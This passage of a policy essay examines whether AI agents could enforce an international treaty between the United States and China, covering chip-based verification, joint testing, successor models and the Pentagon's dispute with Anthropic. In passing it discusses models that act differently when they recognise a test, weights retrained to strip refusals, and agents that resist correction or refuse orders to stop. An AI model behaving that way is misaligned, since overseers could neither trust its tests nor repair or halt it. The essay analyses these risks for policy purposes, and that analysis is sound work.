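A chip can check that a model is the approved version, but the model still has to behave as its designers intended. The most important test would come after one state had gained a decisive lead, a situation no government or AI system has been in.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) offers some encouragement. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but did not improve behaviour in separate audits.

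This suggests that developers should teach an agent the purpose of a treaty as well as examples of breaches. It also means a good score on inspectors' tests could mislead if the developer had trained the agent on similar cases. The experiments concerned ethics in general, and obeying a treaty against a government's wishes may be harder to teach.

A later assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), is less encouraging. In it, Jack Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside AI models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers can therefore sometimes get good behaviour to carry over to new contexts, but not yet reliably enough for a rival to rely on when deciding whether to disarm.

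Reading an agent's written reasoning would help less than one might expect. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked AI models about customary international law. The models correctly explained how lawyers identify a customary rule and gave plausible answers. But further questioning showed that they had relied on general literature, including reports by non-profit groups, and had not looked for the official practice that the method requires.

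The two governments might accept agents that reached the right answers by unorthodox methods. They could test the agents together until both governments were satisfied that the results were predictable. But some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so the agents might still act differently in a real crisis.

### What a rival would have to verify

Even if training worked perfectly, China would need evidence that the United States was using only the models it had tested. The table lists the main things China would have to establish.

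| What China needs to know | How it might check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The known models follow the rule | Joint testing | A model may recognise the test |
| Nobody has retrained them | Chips compare each model with an approved copy | The chips may have a hidden weakness |
| There are no secret models | Chip registers, electricity records and spying | A small data centre may escape notice |
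| Later models will keep the rule | Current models refuse to help build a successor without it | People or other models may build one |
| Permitted research won't produce new weapons | Monitoring of scientific work | Monitoring may expose secrets or slow useful research |

Retraining is a serious danger because, as Patell and Guest note, anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can easily undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. A leading state would have that access to its own models unless the chips prevented it. Treaty-following AI alone therefore gives a rival little protection against a government that has decided to break its commitments.

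Keeping a rule intact across successor models is even harder. If each new generation has a 95 percent chance of preserving the rule, the chance that it survives ten generations is only about 60 percent. At 99 percent per generation, it is about 90 percent. AI companies release new models several times a year, so ten generations could pass within a single presidential term.

How soon China noticed a breach would also depend on which promise was broken. It would notice quickly if a promised transfer of money or chips did not arrive. After a cyberattack, it might know it had been attacked but struggle to prove that an American agent was responsible. If the United States broke a promise not to automate AI research in its own laboratories, China might not find out until the resulting lead was decisive.

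### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has already clashed with an AI company over whether the company could restrict military use of its AI. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude, but its contract prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered it to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's account, he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

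President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* points out an apparent tension in his position, since he also said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

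The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Thayer (2026) defends this view on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argues that a company may refuse the government's business, but that commanders can't plan properly if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also accused the government of punishing it for its views on AI safety.

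The courts have divided, partly because Hegseth used two different laws:

- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic at an early stage of its case there.
- On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case.
- On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation before her as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim".
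- On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

A US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, warned that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing, but it had not decided by 20 November.

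### Whether a leading state would accept such limits

The dispute does not show that the United States would reject treaty-following AI. Anthropic chose its restrictions by itself, and no rival country conceded anything in return. The American government would negotiate a treaty's limits, and China's AI agents would have to obey them too.

But Katsas's worry that an agent might refuse an order in the middle of a battle would apply at least as strongly if the refusal depended on an international tribunal's reading of a treaty. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" could still exclude uses that would breach a treaty, because a treaty in force is law. However, the government's own lawyers would normally decide what was lawful, and in 2002 they concluded that waterboarding was. Treaty-following agents take away some of that discretion, which makes them valuable to a rival but also gives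 a government a reason to refuse them.

A leader might accept limits on particular uses more readily than limits on its overall power. Aarne and Petrie distinguish promises to respect other states' sovereignty from promises to preserve the balance of power. The leader would much prefer to promise respect for sovereignty, because it could then keep its lead and most of the economic benefits. A state that was behind might insist on preserving the balance, because it could be too weak to negotiate by the time it discovered a new threat to its security.

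A government might also want these controls for its own protection. If AI systems made up most of a country's armed forces, whoever controlled those systems could control the country. Chips that enforced the proper chain of command could help an elected government prevent a coup. That would give it a reason to pay for much of the same technology, but not to let a foreign state help set the rules.

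### The cost of a rule that nobody can change

Making a rule permanent would reduce the type shift problem, because a later president could not simply remove it. Permanence would also make mistakes harder to fix. Patell and Guest note that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI system's goals essential for preventing accidents. A model that resisted any attempt to weaken its treaty rule might also resist a necessary repair. A government could use the same methods to make a foolish or malicious rule permanent.

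The two countries could use chips that accept only updates both have approved. Neither could then drop the rule alone, but either could delay an urgent repair to win a concession on something else. Each government would at least need to be able to switch off its own AI agents in an emergency.

An off switch is compatible with a ban on attacks, since an agent that is switched off can't attack anyone, but much less compatible with a duty to pay. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following AI could make promises to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable, and an agent in charge of the payments might refuse an order to stop them. But if the United States could switch that agent off, it could keep all 10,000 units without ordering any AI system to break the treaty.
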